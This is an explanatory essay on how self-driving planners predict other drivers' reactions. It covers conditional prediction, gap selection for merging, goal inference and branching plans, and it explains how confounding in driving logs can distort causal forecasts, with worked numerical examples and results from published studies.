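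The argument applies to roads even though the rates for dining-hall robots don't, since cars are faster and their collisions are more serious. Even a better forecast of what drivers do when left alone leaves out drivers braking to let the ego car in.

### Forecasting a reaction to each candidate

The most direct remedy is to give the prediction model the candidate trajectory as an input, so it produces a separate forecast for each candidate. Researchers call this conditional prediction. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) describes such a model, built at Waymo and the University of Pennsylvania to answer questions of the form "If I take action X, what will agent B do?"

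The network receives the lanes, the traffic lights and the recent motion of everyone nearby, together called x. It can also receive a planned trajectory s_A for one car, A. For another car, B, it returns a weighted set of possible trajectories over the next 15 seconds, as an estimate of p(s_B | s_A, x). It was trained on 19 million scenes of recorded driving. In 95% of the training examples, it received the path that A went on to drive. In the other 5%, it received no plan for A, so it also learned the ordinary forecast p(s_B | x).

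Comparing the two forecasts gives a measure of how much A's plan influences B. Tolstaya and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a list of possible futures, leaving out x for brevity, it is

D(s_A) = Σ p(s_B | s_A) × log [ p(s_B | s_A) / p(s_B) ]

In the left-turn example, with invented numbers, the ego car turns in 20% of such situations. The oncoming driver brakes in 70% of the cases where it turns and 5% of those where it waits, or 18% overall. For the turn, D = 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.18) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.82) ≈ 0.65. For waiting, D ≈ 0.08, because the driver then does roughly what the ordinary forecast predicted. Averaging over the ego car's possible plans, weighted by their probability, gives 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.08 ≈ 0.19. This average is the mutual information between the two cars' futures, which Tolstaya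 and colleagues use as an interactivity score.

The test used more than 8 million pairs of cars and compared B's predicted positions with its real ones. Averaged over the six most likely predicted futures, weighted by probability, the error fell about 10%, from 3.486 to 3.142 metres, when the model was given A's path. The error of the best of the six futures fell only 3%, from 1.207 to 1.170 metres. Knowing A's path therefore mainly helped the network judge which future was likely, such as whether B would yield or drive on, and did less to improve the predicted futures themselves. On Argoverse, a public benchmark, giving the model the recording car's path lowered the best-of-six error by only about 1%.

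These averages include many pairs of cars that hardly affect each other. The gain was larger for pairs with high interactivity scores, though it dipped at the very highest scores, where many of the cars were almost stationary. The score also helps to decide which cars to consider. When Tolstaya and colleagues predicted the ego car's path from only a few of the other cars in a scene, choosing the highest-scoring cars worked better than choosing the nearest ones, for up to four cars.

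Conditional prediction has two practical weaknesses. The model learns from manoeuvres that drivers chose, so it has little to go on when a candidate is unusual. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, show a case in which the predicted drivers fail to react to such a candidate and collide with the ego car. They expect the scoring step to reject it, which is safe but pushes the planner back towards what human drivers usually do. Tolstaya and colleagues suggest checking how probable a plan is before trusting the forecast for it. (Whether the forecast reaction is an effect of the plan, or only tends to accompany it, is a separate question.)

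The other weakness is computing time, because conditional prediction needs a forecast for each candidate plan, while a planner that uses one fixed forecast runs its predictor once. Huang and colleagues compare roughly 10 to 30 candidates. On one graphics card, their prediction took 68 milliseconds without conditioning, 928 with conditioning when the candidates were processed one at a time, and 145 when they were processed together. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, describes a general trade-off in which more candidates improve the plan but take more time. It also cites a planner that nearly halves its running time, without driving worse, by discarding weak candidates early.

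### Merging when the gaps are too small

*Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (Isele, 2019) presents a planner for merging when the gaps are shorter than the car. It uses hand-written rules instead of the trained network that Tolstaya and colleagues use.

The planner first chooses a gap to aim for. It estimates the chance of merging into each gap from the gap's size, its distance and the willingness of the driver behind it to yield. Then it considers which gaps would remain if the attempt failed. A nearby gap with a 50% chance followed by another at 50% is better than a distant gap with a 60% chance and nothing after it, because the chance of merging into one of the two is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%.

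The choice of gap determines which driver the ego car has to negotiate with. For that driver, the planner makes one prediction in which the ego car is absent and the driver follows the lane, and another in which the driver brakes in response to the ego car. It attributes the whole difference between them to the ego car. Isele calls this counterfactual reasoning, though in Pearl's terms it compares two interventions. Isele also admits that it is an approximation, since a real driver may brake because of a car three places ahead.

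The planner then simulates several ways of moving towards the gap under both predictions. It rejects any that would leave the ego car without an escape if the driver didn't yield. The car may therefore edge towards the gap, but only while it can still slow down and return to its own lane.

After each move, the planner revises its estimate of the driver's willingness to yield:

new estimate = α × old estimate + (1 − α) × observation

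The observation is 1 if the driver is yielding and 0 if not, and α sets how slowly the estimate changes. The estimate starts at 0.5 for every driver. With α = 0.8, one sign of yielding raises it to 0.6 and one attempt to block lowers it to 0.4. The ego car's own movement produces the evidence for its next decision.

In simulation, with gaps averaging 2.4 metres, the planner took an average of 15.2 seconds to merge when it considered only one gap ahead and 14.4 seconds when it also considered a fallback. With gaps of 9.6 metres, both versions took 4.5 seconds. Isele varied only the depth of this search, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model of the other driver's reaction contributed. Isele also wrote the rules that the simulated drivers followed, though the planner did not have access to them.

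Modeling the interaction with one driver at a time keeps the calculation fast enough to run about ten times a second. If the planner considered ten drivers together, and each could either brake or carry on, it would have to check 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

### Inferring a driver's goal

A driver's destination, like their willingness to yield, is hidden. The destination matters because a car about to leave a roundabout won't block the entry after its exit. IGP2, the system in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020), infers the destination by running a planner in reverse. It lists the places a car could be heading for, calculates the best route to each, and checks how much sense the car's driving so far would make for each one.

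For a goal G, let r̂ be the reward of the best possible trajectory to G from where the system first saw the car. The reward combines driving time, comfort and safe distance. Let r̄ be the reward of a trajectory that does what the car has actually done so far and then continues as well as possible to G. The likelihood of the observed driving is

L = exp(r̄ − r̂)

If the car has done nothing that wastes time on the way to G, r̄ equals r̂ and L is 1. Suppose a car in a roundabout moves to the outer lane and slows down. To use invented numbers, this might reduce the reward by 0.5 for a driver who means to leave at the next exit and by 3 for one who means to go further round. The likelihoods are then 0.61 and 0.05, so if the two goals were equally probable beforehand, the probability that the driver means to leave at the next exit is now 0.61/0.66, or about 92%. The system repeats this calculation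 as the car moves.

IGP2 runs 30 simulations every second. In each one, it draws a goal and a route for every other car according to these probabilities and tries a sequence of manoeuvres for the ego car. Likelier goals therefore appear in more simulations. Albrecht and colleagues tested IGP2 in four small traffic scenes, with 100 variations of each, and compared it with planners without goal inference. The table gives average driving times in seconds.

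| Planner | Lane change behind an exiting car | Junction | Roundabout | Merge at a queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGP2 | 5.97 | 7.24 | 8.54 | 10.83 |
| IGP2, likeliest goal only | 5.99 | 7.23 | 8.36 | 10.40 |
| Constant-speed forecast | 6.04 | 9.80 | 10.49 | 12.83 |
| Always gives way | 6.01 | 12.89 | 10.90 | 16.78 |

A planner with a fixed forecast freezes in situations like the merge. A car approaching a queue stops early and leaves a space. A driver going straight on or turning would have no reason to stop there, so IGP2 adds "stopping here" to the list of possible goals, infers that the driver is leaving room, and merges into the space.

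Planning for only the most likely goal was slightly faster in two scenes. But Albrecht and colleagues then made the other car do something unexpected, such as slowing down as if to leave the roundabout and then accelerating past the exit. The version that planned for only one goal had collisions in 2–3% of these runs, while full IGP2 had none.

The test conditions favour IGP2 because the other cars chose from the same list of manoeuvres that it uses to explain their behaviour, and the program that recognises a car's current manoeuvre was simulated. Real drivers sometimes miss their exits or brake for no visible reason, and Albrecht and colleagues leave human irrationality for future work.

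### Plans that branch

Even a planner with good estimates of how a driver might react can be too timid if it has to commit to a single trajectory. Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021), in *Contingencies from Observations*, use the left turn to explain why. Suppose that an oncoming driver never yields while the ego car stays behind the line, but yields 60% of the time if it edges into the junction. Turning after the driver yields costs 1 second and waiting for the oncoming car to pass costs 6. Turning when the driver doesn't yield risks a crash, so count it as 100. (Again the numbers are invented.)

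Call the first move a (stay or edge forward), the driver's reaction r, the later move b (turn or wait) and the cost C. Three kinds of planner solve three different problems:

- A fixed plan chooses a and b together to minimise Σ P(r | a) × C(a, b, r).
- A contingency plan chooses a to minimise Σ P(r | a) × [the lowest C(a, b, r) over b].
- A joint plan chooses a, b and r to minimise C(a, b, r).

"Edge forward, then turn" has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 100 = 40.6 as a fixed plan, so the best fixed plan is to wait, with a loss of 6. A planner limited to fixed plans waits even with the right probabilities, because the later move has to suit both reactions. A contingency plan can edge forward, then turn if the driver yields and wait if not, which lowers the expected loss to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3. A joint planner treats the driver's reaction as something it can choose. It picks "edge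 forward, driver yields, turn", with a predicted loss of 1 second, and in the 40% of cases where the driver doesn't yield, it drives at a car that hasn't stopped.

Rhinehart and colleagues trained a network that generates every car's next position from the previous positions of all the cars and one random number per car. To plan, they choose the self-driving car's numbers and draw the other cars' numbers at random. The chosen numbers determine how the self-driving car responds to the others, so its plan can branch at every step depending on what they do.

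They tested this in CARLA on three scenarios: a left turn across the path of a driver who may yield, overtaking a car that may speed up to block, and a right turn into an occupied lane. Each planner ran each scenario 30 times, at locations absent from the training data. The first number in each cell is the number of runs in which the car reached its goal as quickly as an expert and without a near-collision. The number in brackets is the total number of runs in which it reached the goal.

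| Planner | Left turn | Overtaking | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores other cars | 16 (30) | 8 (10) | 2 (15) |
| Fixed plan | 0 (30) | 0 (30) | 0 (30) |
| Joint plan | 9 (30) | 12 (29) | 9 (23) |
| MFP, a learned predictor with fixed plans | 9 (30) | 9 (16) | 9 (9) |
| Contingency plan | 28 (29) | 27 (27) | 27 (27) |

With the fixed plan, the car always arrived, but slowly, because it waited even for drivers who would have yielded. The joint plan led to near-collisions whenever the other driver didn't yield. MFP models how the ego car influences other drivers, but its plans don't branch. It drove like an expert in 27 of 90 runs, against 82 for the contingency planner. In these scenarios, then, forecasting other drivers' reactions helped little unless the plan could branch in response.

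Rhinehart and colleagues built their scenarios around a driver who reveals an intention at a known moment, which suits contingency planning. They also wrote the programs that generated the training data, and those programs went through the same sequence of decisions. A real junction has more than one other driver, and it is harder to tell whether they are yielding.

Other planners limit the branching to save time. *CoPlanner* (2025) plans eight seconds ahead and lets the plan branch only after the first four. DTPP, a tree planner, extends several possible trajectories for its own car in two stages. It predicts the other drivers' responses to each branch and uses a learned cost function to decide which branches to extend.

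### Whether reaction models improve driving

Huang and colleagues tested the same planner with four sources of predictions: their conditional network, the same network without the candidate plan as input, a formula that assumes each car keeps its speed and turning rate, and an "oracle" that supplied the recorded future. Across 2,246 recorded city scenes, the conditional network led to better choices than the unconditional one and came close to the oracle. The formula did clearly worse than both networks.

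Plans counted as better if they were closer to what the human driver did. The test was open-loop, which Huang and colleagues name as a limitation. The oracle is also limited, because it uses what the other drivers did after the human's manoeuvre for every candidate. For any other manoeuvre, that is just another fixed forecast.

Closed-loop tests have been less encouraging. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) tested DTPP and two other planners that combine prediction with planning. They ran each planner with its own predictions, with perfect ones and with none. In reactive traffic, "perfect" meant the responses that the simulated cars would actually make to the plan. They used the 1,118 nuPlan scenes on which Dauner and colleagues tested PDM-Closed, and the harder interPlan scenes.

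Perfect predictions did not lead to better driving. In one scene, DTPP hit a pedestrian when it had perfect predictions but missed the pedestrian when it used its own inaccurate ones. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that these planners don't use their predictions properly, and that the candidate plans matter more than the predictions. In a scene that required several lane changes in a row, none of the four learned methods they show proposed a lane change. Distelzweig and colleagues added candidates for the other lanes on the route to PDM-Closed, used predictions mainly to check for collisions, and set a new best result on interPlan.

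The tests are partly to blame. Most of the 1,118 scenes need little more than lane following. Replayed cars don't react to the ego car, so a planner can't count on them to yield, and IDM traffic is only a little better. Peng and colleagues describe an IDM car that always takes the right of way at a junction as if the ego car weren't there, whereas their learned traffic model yields as a human driver would. Such a benchmark doesn't reward a planner for predicting that other drivers will yield.

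Reactive drivers may also help during training, though the evidence from 2026 is mixed. *MAPLE* (2026) trains an end-to-end system in which simulated road users respond to the ego car, and reports better closed-loop driving than when it simulates only the ego car's motion. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports up to 27.0% fewer collisions on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, and up to 79.5% fewer in dense traffic. But its baseline is open-loop training, so the gain could come partly from training on the consequences of the ego car's own errors. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) found no consistent benefit from replacing replayed traffic with simulated traffic meant to react, but the simulated cars closely copied their recorded paths, so the result doesn't count against reactive training.

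In September 2026, some of the same researchers who had found no benefit from perfect predictions published a more positive result. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, note that the strongest nuPlan planners that reason about other cars still assumed constant speeds. Their planner starts with a few distinct candidate plans, such as keeping the lane, merging early or merging late, at various speeds. For each one it runs SMART, the learned traffic model, and at every step replaces SMART's move for the ego car with the candidate's next move, so the other cars respond to that move.

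The planner then improves each candidate separately by trying many small variations in steering and acceleration, keeping the best, and searching again around those. It keeps the forecast of the other cars fixed during this search, so it needs only one forecast per starting candidate, and it penalizes moving too far from that candidate. *INTERACT* reports the best scores so far on nuPlan and interPlan, with the largest gains in interactive scenes. The planner also has lane-change candidates and a finer search than competing planners, so its higher scores alone don't show how much the predicted reactions contribute.

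The method assumes that drivers respond mainly to what the ego car is trying to do and much less to its exact path. That is plausible for a driver deciding whether to let someone merge early or late. It is less plausible in traffic like that in Isele's simulations, where each driver begins to block or yield once the ego car has moved a certain distance sideways. Shifting the ego car's path by half a metre could then change a driver's reaction, but the planner would still rely on the old forecast.

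## Why a predicted outcome may not be the effect of the action

Tolstaya and colleagues' conditional network learns from recordings what other drivers did after someone made a particular move. A planner uses such a network to forecast what other drivers will do if the ego car makes that move. Their actual response can differ a lot from the forecast, because the people in the recordings had reasons for moving when they did, and the recordings don't contain all of those reasons.

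### Pulling out in front of a driver who means to yield

Suppose a human driver is waiting to join a busy road and a car approaches. In 30% of such situations, the approaching driver is inclined to yield and gives a small sign of it, such as a nod. The waiting driver responds to these signs, pulling out in 90% of the cases where the other driver is inclined to yield and in 10% of the others. When the waiting driver pulls out, the approaching driver gives way 95% of the time if inclined to yield and 20% of the time otherwise. The recording contains the positions and speeds of both cars, but not these signs. These invented rates give the following counts for 10,000 situations.

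| | Yielding mood | Other mood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Human pulls out | 2,700 | 700 | 3,400 |
| Human pulls out and the other driver gives way | 2,565 | 140 | 2,705 |
| Other driver gives way if the ego car always pulls out | 2,850 | 1,400 | 4,250 |

In the logs, the other driver gave way in 2,705 of the 3,400 cases (about 80%) where the human pulled out. A network trained on enough of these logs will predict roughly that rate, and it will do well on held-out recordings because the same humans chose when to pull out in those too. But a planner that pulls out regardless of the nod will encounter drivers of each mood in their usual proportions, and the other driver will give way in only 42.5% of cases.

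The two quantities differ only in how they weight the mood m:

- P(gives way | pulls out) = Σ P(gives way | pulls out, m) × P(m | pulls out)
- P(gives way | do(pulls out)) = Σ P(gives way | pulls out, m) × P(m)

When the human pulled out, 79% of the approaching drivers were in the yielding mood, compared with 30% overall. The predicted outcome matches the effect of the action if no unrecorded factor influences both the move and the outcome. That would be true here if the human couldn't see the nod, or if the mood didn't affect whether the driver gave way.

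Recording the nod also solves the problem if the network receives it as an input. The forecast is then 95% with a nod and 20% without, and both are correct for a planner whose cameras can detect nods. This works only because humans sometimes pulled out without a nod. Otherwise, the logs would contain no evidence about that case, and the forecast for it would be a guess.

Logs from self-driving cars have an advantage over logs of human driving here. A planner can respond only to its inputs, so a log of all its inputs contains every outside factor that influenced its choice. Engineers can lose this advantage by training the prediction network on a reduced version of the log, such as a list of positions and speeds.

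Another remedy is to randomise some of the moves. If a coin toss replaced half of the human's decisions in the example, the rate in the logs would fall from 80% to 57.5%, and if it replaced all of them the rate would be 42.5%. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell tested this idea in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), using small simulated coordination tasks where the confounder is the other agents' private intentions. They mixed random actions into expert behaviour and trained 1,240 models on the results. Models trained on more random actions were better at predicting behaviour unlike the expert's, and their errors were up to a hundred times smaller when the agents acted adversarially.

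By contrast, giving a model a better causal graph made no difference when the amount of randomness was held fixed, except when the agents saw only part of the scene or the layout changed. The improvement came from the random actions, but a company can hardly let its cars pull out at random on public roads, so for driving this remedy mostly belongs in simulators and on test tracks.

### Conditioning on a plan that the other driver hasn't seen

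Confounding can arise even when the recording contains everything that mattered at the start. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, object that a conditional network treats the ego car's whole future path as an observation. Over a six-second path, human drivers adjust the later part to what the other driver does in the first few seconds. If a recorded car kept accelerating into a junction, the other driver had probably slowed down already. So when the network is given a path that accelerates into the junction, it tends to predict that the other driver will slow down, as if that driver knew the plan beforehand.

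Tang and colleagues simulate two cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human's car is moving at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5. When both follow a version of the Intelligent Driver Model with random variation, the human's car has the right of way because it would arrive sooner. Tang and colleagues then consider a plan in which the robot's car accelerates hard to 10 metres per second.

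A forecast that conditions on this path, as if the path had been observed while both cars followed the driver model, predicts that the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the path is imposed instead, over 10,000 simulated runs, the human sometimes fails to yield, and collisions occur. Even the humans who yield start to brake much later than the conditional forecast predicts. The common cause in this example is the human's early motion, which influences both cars' later motion, rather than a hidden mood.

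If the planner imposes a path, what the ego car does in its fifth second can't influence another car in its first. Tang and colleagues tested whether Trajectron++, a well-known prediction network, respects this order on the recorded drives of nuScenes. They cut the ego car's six-second path into three equal segments and used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, to measure how much each segment helped to predict the other cars' first two seconds. The second and third segments should have received no credit, but they received about a third as much as the first.

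The leak came from a summary of the ego car's entire path, which Trajectron++ used to predict what the other car would do. When Tang and colleagues removed this summary but kept the input that supplies the path step by step, the credit for the later segments fell to almost zero.

Their accuracy results show that a leaderboard wouldn't catch the problem. Trajectron++'s likelihood score measures how much probability it gave to what really happened. Knowing the ego car's path improved that score by 13.4% with the leak and 4.8% without it, while the distance error of its best guess improved by about 7% either way. A leaderboard ranked by likelihood would favor the leaking network. Tang and colleagues therefore propose that benchmarks compare only networks that pass their test.

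The experiment didn't have either version drive, so it doesn't measure how much the leak worsens driving. The paper also calls the time-order condition only a basic requirement, since a planner may need a prediction for any path, and recommends a detector for paths unlike the training data.

Passing the test also doesn't remove confounding by the nod. A network that reads the ego car's path strictly step by step can still learn that a car that has started to pull out has usually seen a friendly driver, so it forecasts 80%. Running a traffic model forward and overriding the ego car's moves, as *INTERACT* does with SMART, gets the order of events right but has the same problem, because SMART learned its reactions from human driving.

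### When the logs reverse the ranking

In the pulling-out example, the chance of success estimated from the logs is too high. Confounding can also make the worse of two actions look better. This matters more to a planner, because it picks the candidate action with the best predicted outcome.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe a hypothetical medical case. Doctors give a drug mainly to patients with a certain symptom, which only patients with a natural resistance to the disease develop. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. Of the patients who took it, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But if doctors gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to no one.

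*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the probability that a planned sequence of actions leads to a collision, and its planner subtracts a penalty for that risk from each candidate plan's score. People brake hard when they are in danger, so hard braking and collisions occur together in driving data. A risk predictor trained on that data can learn that braking makes a collision more likely, even when braking would prevent one.

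Suppose 5% of situations are dangerous, and drivers brake hard in 80% of those and 2% of the rest. Collisions happen only in dangerous situations, at a rate of 10% with hard braking and 50% without. Then 6.8% of hard-braking cases end in a collision, compared with 0.5% of the others. Hard braking looks about thirteen times as risky, although it cuts the risk in dangerous situations to a fifth. A predictor avoids this mistake if it can recognise every dangerous situation from its inputs, but if it misses some, it will tend to use hard braking as a sign of danger.

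Qu and colleagues add a constraint during training. For each recorded stretch of 1.6 seconds, they make a copy of the action sequence with the same steering but more braking. (The acceleration command runs from −1, full brake, to 1, full throttle, and they lower it by a random amount between 0.1 and 0.5.) The world model rolls out both sequences from the same starting scene. If the predicted risk ρ is higher for the braked copy, the predictor pays a penalty equal to the difference:

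penalty = max(0, ρ(braked copy) − ρ(recorded actions))

averaged over the time steps and the types of event. The method doesn't need to know what would have happened if the driver had braked harder, because it fixes only which of the two predictions may be larger. The penalty can change the risk predictor but not the model that imagines the future. Otherwise training could satisfy it cheaply by making the recorded drive look more dangerous.

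The constraint encodes an engineer's belief about cause and effect, and that belief is sometimes false. Braking can cause a rear-end collision, and an ego car that brakes halfway through the left turn stops in the oncoming lane. Because the penalty is one term in a larger training objective, enough recorded examples of such cases could outweigh it. The penalty also corrects only one known mistake, so an engineer would have to think of any similar mistake about steering and write another rule for it.

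### Why more recordings don't settle the question

Even a very large set of logs can't reveal which correlations are effects, because two different worlds can produce the same logs. Suppose that in the first world, the chance that an approaching driver slows down depends only on the driver's mood, with the same rates of 95% and 20% as before, and the waiting car's action has no effect. In the second world, there are no moods. Humans pull out at random in 34% of cases, and approaching drivers slow down 79.6% of the time if someone pulls out and 23.4% of the time if nobody does.

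Recordings that show only whether the human pulled out and whether the other driver slowed have the same statistics in both worlds, so no number of them would let a planner work out which world it is in. Tolstaya and colleagues' measure of influence is 0.29 for pulling out in both worlds, because it measures how strongly the two events are associated. But if a planner always pulls out, the other driver slows 42.5% of the time in the first world and 79.6% in the second.

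Bareinboim and colleagues prove a causal hierarchy theorem for systems in which each variable is a function of other variables and random outside influences. For almost all such systems, observational probabilities are not enough to answer every question about interventions, and interventional probabilities are not enough to answer every counterfactual question. Exceptions exist, but they have measure zero, so a system drawn at random has probability zero of being one.

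The theorem covers inference from data alone. Much of the same work by Bareinboim and colleagues is about inferring effects from observations combined with partial knowledge of what causes what. Adjusting for a recorded nod is an example, since it assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both drivers. The braking constraint in *SAFER* also adds causal knowledge that is not in the data.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, apply the point to an unprotected left turn, where waiting, creeping forward and accelerating each change what other road users do. They warn that feeding an action into a predictive model doesn't by itself establish how the world would respond to an action nobody took. They suggest supporting such claims with evidence such as controlled experiments, natural experiments and interactive simulation. Simulation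 helps only if the simulated drivers react as real ones would, and a simulator fitted to the same driving logs as the predictive model can have the same confounding.

### Which parts of a planner's model are causal

Bareinboim and colleagues note that scientists who already know the mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics, can compute the effect of an intervention by simulating them. A driving planner typically combines known mechanisms with ones fitted to data.

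| Part of the model | Where it comes from | What can go wrong when the planner imposes an unusual move |
|---|---|---|
| The ego car's motion | Mechanics, such as the bicycle equation | Hard manoeuvres or ice can exceed the equation's limits |
| Whether two objects collide | Geometry | Perception may give the wrong size or position |
| Road layout | Maps and sensors | The map may be out of date, but the move doesn't alter the road |
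| Other drivers' reactions, by formula | An engineer's rule, such as the Intelligent Driver Model | Real drivers may not follow the rule |
| Other drivers' reactions, learned | Recorded driving | Hidden common causes and missing cases |
| Learned risk or cost | Recorded outcomes or expert choices | The same, including reversals such as the one with braking |

In the first three rows, the direction of cause and effect is built in, so the driving logs can't reverse it. In the bicycle equation, the steering angle changes the car's position. In the Intelligent Driver Model, a shrinking gap causes braking, though the formula may still be wrong about how people drive.

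In the pulling-out example, the true chance that the other driver gives way is 42.5%. PDM-Closed's constant-speed forecast would put it at 0%, so the planner would wait too long. A network fitted to the logs would forecast 80%, and a planner relying on it would pull out in front of drivers who don't intend to stop.

Ghosh and colleagues divide the problem in a similar way. In their theorem, the effect of one agent's action is an average of the physical results of everybody's actions, weighted by how likely the other agents are to act in each possible way. Their method learns the physics from demonstrations, but the user must supply the probabilities, which are the main thing a planner doesn't know at a junction.

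How causal a planner's prediction is therefore depends on the scene. When a car steers round a parked van on an empty road, the first three rows cover nearly everything that matters, so the planner can reasonably be said to compute P(outcome | do(action)). In a dense merge, however, the outcome depends on whether one person makes room.

### The argument that capable agents must have learned a causal model

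Another argument is based on competence rather than data. A system that copes well enough with changing conditions perhaps must have learned a causal model, even if nobody built one in.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that if an agent chooses nearly the best action after any of a large set of changes to its environment, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's choices alone. When the agent falls slightly short of the best choice, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall. If the agent always chooses the best action, the observer can reconstruct the model exactly, except in a few finely tuned cases.

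The pulling-out example shows how an agent's choices can reveal causes. Assume that the approaching driver decides whether to yield before the ego car moves. Pulling out earns one point if the driver yields and loses one if not, and waiting earns nothing. Someone varies the share of drivers in a yielding mood and tells the agent the new figure. An agent that always chooses well must switch from waiting to pulling out when the share passes 40%, because the chance of yielding is then one half (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.5). The switching point therefore gives information about how the mood affects yielding. Richens and Everitt's proof repeats this kind of query with many mixtures of interventions until it has determined every variable that affects the agent's reward.

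At the original share of 30%, the right choice is to wait, but a planner that trusts the 80% figure from the logs pulls out. That planner fails the theorem's condition, so the theorem gives no reason to think it has a causal model.

The proof relies on several assumptions, and driving doesn't meet all of them. One is that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward. Driving violates this, since pulling out makes other people brake. This may be the least serious obstacle, because Richens and Everitt expect their result to hold without the assumption, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. Driving clearly meets another assumption, that the best action depends on how the environment behaves.

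The theorem's demanding assumption is that a planner performs nearly as well as possible after every local change to every variable in the environment. PDM-Closed's score more than halved on interPlan. Harder scenes also lower the best achievable score, but another planner later did much better on interPlan, so much of the drop was a real shortfall. The planner built on SMART did far worse among cautious drivers than among cars that SMART also controlled. Neither planner comes close to the robustness that the theorem requires.

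Richens and Everitt also warn that an agent can't learn a causal model, and so can't generalise in their sense, if its training data don't determine one. Their theorem is compatible with Bareinboim and colleagues' and in a way makes it more specific for driving. If the logs don't determine how people react, training on those logs alone can't guarantee good choices after every change in how people behave.

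Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many goals in one fixed environment. They prove that its policy determines the probability P of each transition (that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state) with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Here n is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and the agent must reach every goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. For P = 0.425 and δ = 0.1, P can be estimated to within 23 percentage points if the agent can handle 11 sub-goals, and to within about 7 if it can handle 101. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain a world model.

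The proof uses unusual goals. At the junction, an example would be to bet on whether more than 40 out of 100 drivers of this kind will give way, and then pull out in front of 100 of them. An agent that bets well across different thresholds must in effect know how often such drivers give way. Driving planners take a destination and a scoring rule, and can't be given goals like this.

The environment in the proof also differs from a road. It has finitely many states and its probabilities never change, whereas driving habits vary between towns and times of day. The agent can reach every state from every other, which is not true after a serious crash. It also observes the full state, so nothing like a driver's mood is hidden from it. In the accompanying experiment, the environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the agent learned from trajectories in which it acted at random, which logs of human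 driving lack.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxes some of these conditions by requiring good performance only on average and allowing the agent to randomize its choices. When the agent sees only part of the state, good performance no longer guarantees that the transition probabilities can be recovered from its policy, but an agent that performs well must still distinguish in memory between histories that call for different predictions. Even with full observation, Nayebi has to assume that choosing an action is equivalent to imposing it, and any discrepancy is added to the error. For transition probabilities taken from the logs in the pulling-out example, that discrepancy would be 37 percentage points.

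Nayebi also proves that exact knowledge of every interventional probability generally doesn't determine the counterfactuals.

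## How learned world models are used to choose a trajectory

Tolstaya and colleagues' network forecasts only where other road users will be. A learned world model can forecast the whole scene, including things other than road users, such as a puddle. It usually learns from driving logs too, so hidden common causes like the friendly nod can distort its forecasts in the same way.

Developers train such a model on triples taken from recorded drives. Each triple contains a history (the last second or two of sensor data), an action (how the ego car moved next) and a future (what the sensors recorded afterwards). The network receives the history and the action and must predict the future. Nobody needs to label the images, because the recording already contains the future to be predicted. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two seconds of front-camera images as the history, the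 change in position and heading over the next half second as the action, and the image at the end of that half second as the future. To look further ahead, a planner adds the prediction to the history, takes the next half second of the candidate trajectory as the action, and runs the network again, so eight runs cover four seconds.

Some networks predict camera images, which show everything a camera would record but take a lot of computing. Some predict an overhead grid of the road, vehicles and pedestrians. Others predict only a latent representation, which takes less computing than an image but can't be read directly by an engineer.

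A driving log records only one action for each situation. If the driver in a left-turn recording waited, the log doesn't show what would have happened if the driver had turned, so the model has to extrapolate from other junctions where drivers did turn. Some actions are rare throughout the data. *Driving into the Future* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) cut the 700 training drives of nuScenes into 1,048 clips and sorted them into 352 combinations of steering angle and speed. A large share of the data showed gentle steering at 10 to 20 metres per second. To balance it, the paper sampled 36 clips from every combination that had any, repeating clips where necessary. This gave 7,272 clips, which implies that 202 combinations had at least one clip and 150 had none. Many of the empty combinations are probably manoeuvres that no driver attempts, such as a sharp turn at motorway speed, but the model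 has no examples of their consequences.

### Generating futures and ranking them

Wang and colleagues' system, Drive-WM, generates a video for each candidate. One planning step works as follows:

1. VAD, an existing end-to-end planner, proposes trajectories for three commands: go straight, turn left and turn right.
2. For each trajectory, a video generator produces what the car's six cameras would record. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in 50 steps.
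3. An object detector and a network that draws lane maps process the generated video as if it came from real cameras.
4. A scoring rule multiplies an object reward (distance from other road users) by a map reward (distance from the kerb and closeness to the lane's centreline), and the planner takes the trajectory with the highest product.

The planner can repeat these steps from the end of the chosen trajectory and so build up a longer plan.

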